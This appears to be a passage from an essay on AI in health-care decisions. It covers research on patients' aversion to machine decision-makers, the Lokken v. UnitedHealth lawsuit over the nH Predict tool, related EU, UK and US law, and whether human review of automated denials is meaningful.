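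The aversion was linked to a belief that machines can neither fully think nor feel. This belief resembles the premise that a machine can't weigh a person's case, but a statistical link doesn't establish that the belief causes the aversion. Bigman and Gray therefore tried to reduce the aversion in three further studies, by limiting the machine to advice or by making it seem more capable of experience or more expert. Some of these approaches showed promise, but they still call the aversion "difficult to eliminate". People had much less experience of talking to machines in 2018, so the reaction may have changed since.

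In *Medical AI and human dignity*, Formosa, Rogers and colleagues (2022) gave participants imaginary health care decisions and varied whether a human or an AI decided, whether the outcome was good or bad, and whether the decision was a diagnosis or an allocation of resources. Participants generally preferred human decision-makers and found AI dehumanising. But in diagnosis, their sense of being treated with respect depended more on who decided, while in allocation it depended more on the outcome.

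Formosa told Hospital + Healthcare's *AI in health* that people worried AI couldn't account for their uniqueness, and generally preferred it to assist a clinician. They seemed less concerned about its use in allocating care, such as deciding who gets an appointment with a specialist, because they saw it as fair or impartial. This makes sense because patients who want someone to understand their bodies when they are diagnosed also want to know, when they are in a queue, that nobody has jumped it.

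These are reactions to imagined cases, and waiting for a specialist is very different from being refused a liver. The outcome also affected how respected people felt. If the same procedure feels more dignified to people who win, feelings of respect can't settle whether it wrongs those who lose. In the interviews about kidney allocation, most participants thought AI could be useful, but most also wanted substantial human oversight. People apparently object less to a machine being involved than to it making the final decision.

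### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

A lawsuit in Minnesota concerns who made the final decisions about thousands of older Americans' care. The insurer UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that provide Medicare benefits. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages claims for care after a hospital stay and has a program, nH Predict, that estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility by comparing her with similar patients.

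The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken's records show the fractures, that someone appealed on his behalf and that it didn't cover his care after the denial, but it denies any wrongdoing.

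The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) summarises the plaintiffs' complaint against UnitedHealth. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors, regardless of what the patient's own doctor recommended, and threatened to dismiss employees who did not follow it. They also allege that patients who won an appeal were promptly denied again, and that the company paid the few claims that got close to the end of the four-stage appeals process, so that none ever reached a court. The Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that plaintiffs claim to have paid up to $70,000 for continuing care.

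Press reports often say that the program has a 90% error rate, based on the allegation that over 90% of appealed denials are reversed. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to about 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 could be mostly right or mostly wrong, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. UnitedHealth denies the allegation and adds that part of it seems to rely on figures for the whole market. A high reversal rate is still a good reason to check the denials that nobody challenged.

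UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that only doctors deny coverage. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve coverage, and they refer doubtful cases to about 122 doctors called medical directors. These doctors review each patient's clinical information and, the company says, don't rely on nH Predict. The coordinators use the program to plan for patients' discharge and to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to stay.

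Even on this account, the prediction can affect a patient's chances. A patient reviewed on day 15 might be referred to a medical director then, while one reviewed on day 25 would keep her coverage until that day. The program still influences which cases reach a doctor, and when, even if a doctor signs every denial.

In February 2025 the court dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but it let the two based on the insurance contract continue. UnitedHealth promises in its documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make coverage decisions, so the question is whether it kept that promise. The court also excused the plaintiffs from finishing the appeals process. Assuming their allegations were true, as it had to at that stage, it reasoned that further appeals would be futile and that patients who went without care in the meantime could suffer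 harm that later payment wouldn't repair. It did not find that the allegations were true.

The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the purpose of nH Predict, on whether the program was designed to replace doctors' judgement, and on the work of the company's AI Review Board, but not the source code. The order cites a Senate investigation which found that the company's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because the company began using both at the same time, the increase doesn't show how much nH Predict alone contributed. The court left for later the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage.

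That question was still open in the autumn of 2026. On 1 September, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence and moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October (*Minute Entry*, 2026). When the company filed its new answer three days later, the court had not yet allowed the case to proceed as a class action. Under magistrate judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs had until 31 December to request class status, and the case was expected to be ready for trial in December 2027, but the September changes may delay both.

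The plaintiffs' theory of damages comes close to the philosophical argument. In Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they claim that members overpaid for their insurance because they didn't get the review they were promised. On that theory, a member could have lost something even if a doctor would also have refused her. But the insurer owes her a human decision only because it sold her one. A patient whose insurer never promised one would have no such claim, even if respect for her as a person required it.

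### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A decision that uses health data also requires explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

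The word "solely" could have made the right easy to avoid, but in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an allocator may fall under Article 22 when staff nominally decide but nearly always follow its output. In 2025 the court ruled that people subject to automated decisions are entitled to a clear explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. The United Kingdom loosened its version of these rules in 2025 but kept stricter limits for decisions that use health data. Its test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement" in the decision.

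The EU's AI Act would also require operators of systems it classes as high-risk to assign people who can understand the output, guard against relying on it too much, and override it. These systems include those that public bodies use to decide who is eligible for health care and those that prioritise emergency patients. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 or later, so at the end of 2026 patients rely mainly on data protection law and national rules.

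American rules focus on denials of care. Medicare Advantage insurers must consider each patient's circumstances, and a doctor or another suitable professional must review any denial based on medical need. In 2024 the agency that runs Medicare stated that a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending care after a hospital stay. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified professional, not an AI tool, to make any denial based on medical need. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas have passed related laws. But the federal law that defeated five of the claims against UnitedHealth overrides most state rules on Medicare Advantage plans, so these state laws probably wouldn't protect someone in Lokken's position.

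Letting a machine approve care but not refuse it works reasonably well for insurance, because approving one patient's treatment doesn't directly use up another's. It doesn't work for livers, because every offer to one patient passes over everyone ranked below her. A surgeon considers whether the liver suits the patient at the top, but nobody considers whether the others should have ranked higher. Requiring human review of every refusal would mean quickly reviewing hundreds of people for each organ. Human scrutiny of liver allocation therefore has to come earlier, when officials choose the formula and doctors check patients' records.

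### When review is only a formality

Explanation, appeal and human review are often listed together, but they meet different parts of the argument:

| Safeguard | What it can provide | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | A justification addressed to the person | It states her score but not why the score should decide |
| Appeal | Someone who answers for the result and can reverse it | She doesn't know about it, can't manage it, or dies first |
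| Human review before refusal | Someone who weighs her case | The reviewer lacks the time, information or freedom to disagree |

An explanation alone does not correct a mistaken decision, and an appeal helps mainly those who use it. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests in 2023, that patients appealed about 12% of the refusals, and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded, which makes roughly 300,000 reversals. If even a tenth of the unchallenged refusals were wrong, another 280,000 requests were wrongly refused. The patients were old or ill, and some were unable to fill in forms.

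Human review before a refusal doesn't depend on the patient having the energy to appeal, but the reviewer may not actually consider the case. In a separate lawsuit, patients of the insurer Cigna allege that its doctors used an automated system to deny claims in batches, at about one a second. The patients filed a request on 30 October for a class of 3 million members, as Hoff (2026) reports in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. If the allegation is true, doctors put their names on denials without weighing the cases, and it is hard to believe that this showed patients more respect than a careful program would have.

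Pressure to agree with a prediction can have the same effect even when staff are not rushed. HEALTH CARE un-covered says that internal naviHealth documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the program projected. For a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. If the target applied to the average stay instead, a coordinator who let one patient stay five days longer would have to cut five days from other patients' stays. Either way, staff who were formally allowed to depart from the prediction would have had a strong reason not to.

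A high rate of agreement between reviewers and the program doesn't prove that review is a formality, because the program may usually be right. An institution could test whether reviewers catch mistakes by adding a few invented cases with obvious errors, such as a patient with a newly broken hip who is predicted to walk home the next day. If the reviewers approve the program's refusal of care, a real patient in that position isn't getting a human decision, even though a person signs the refusal.
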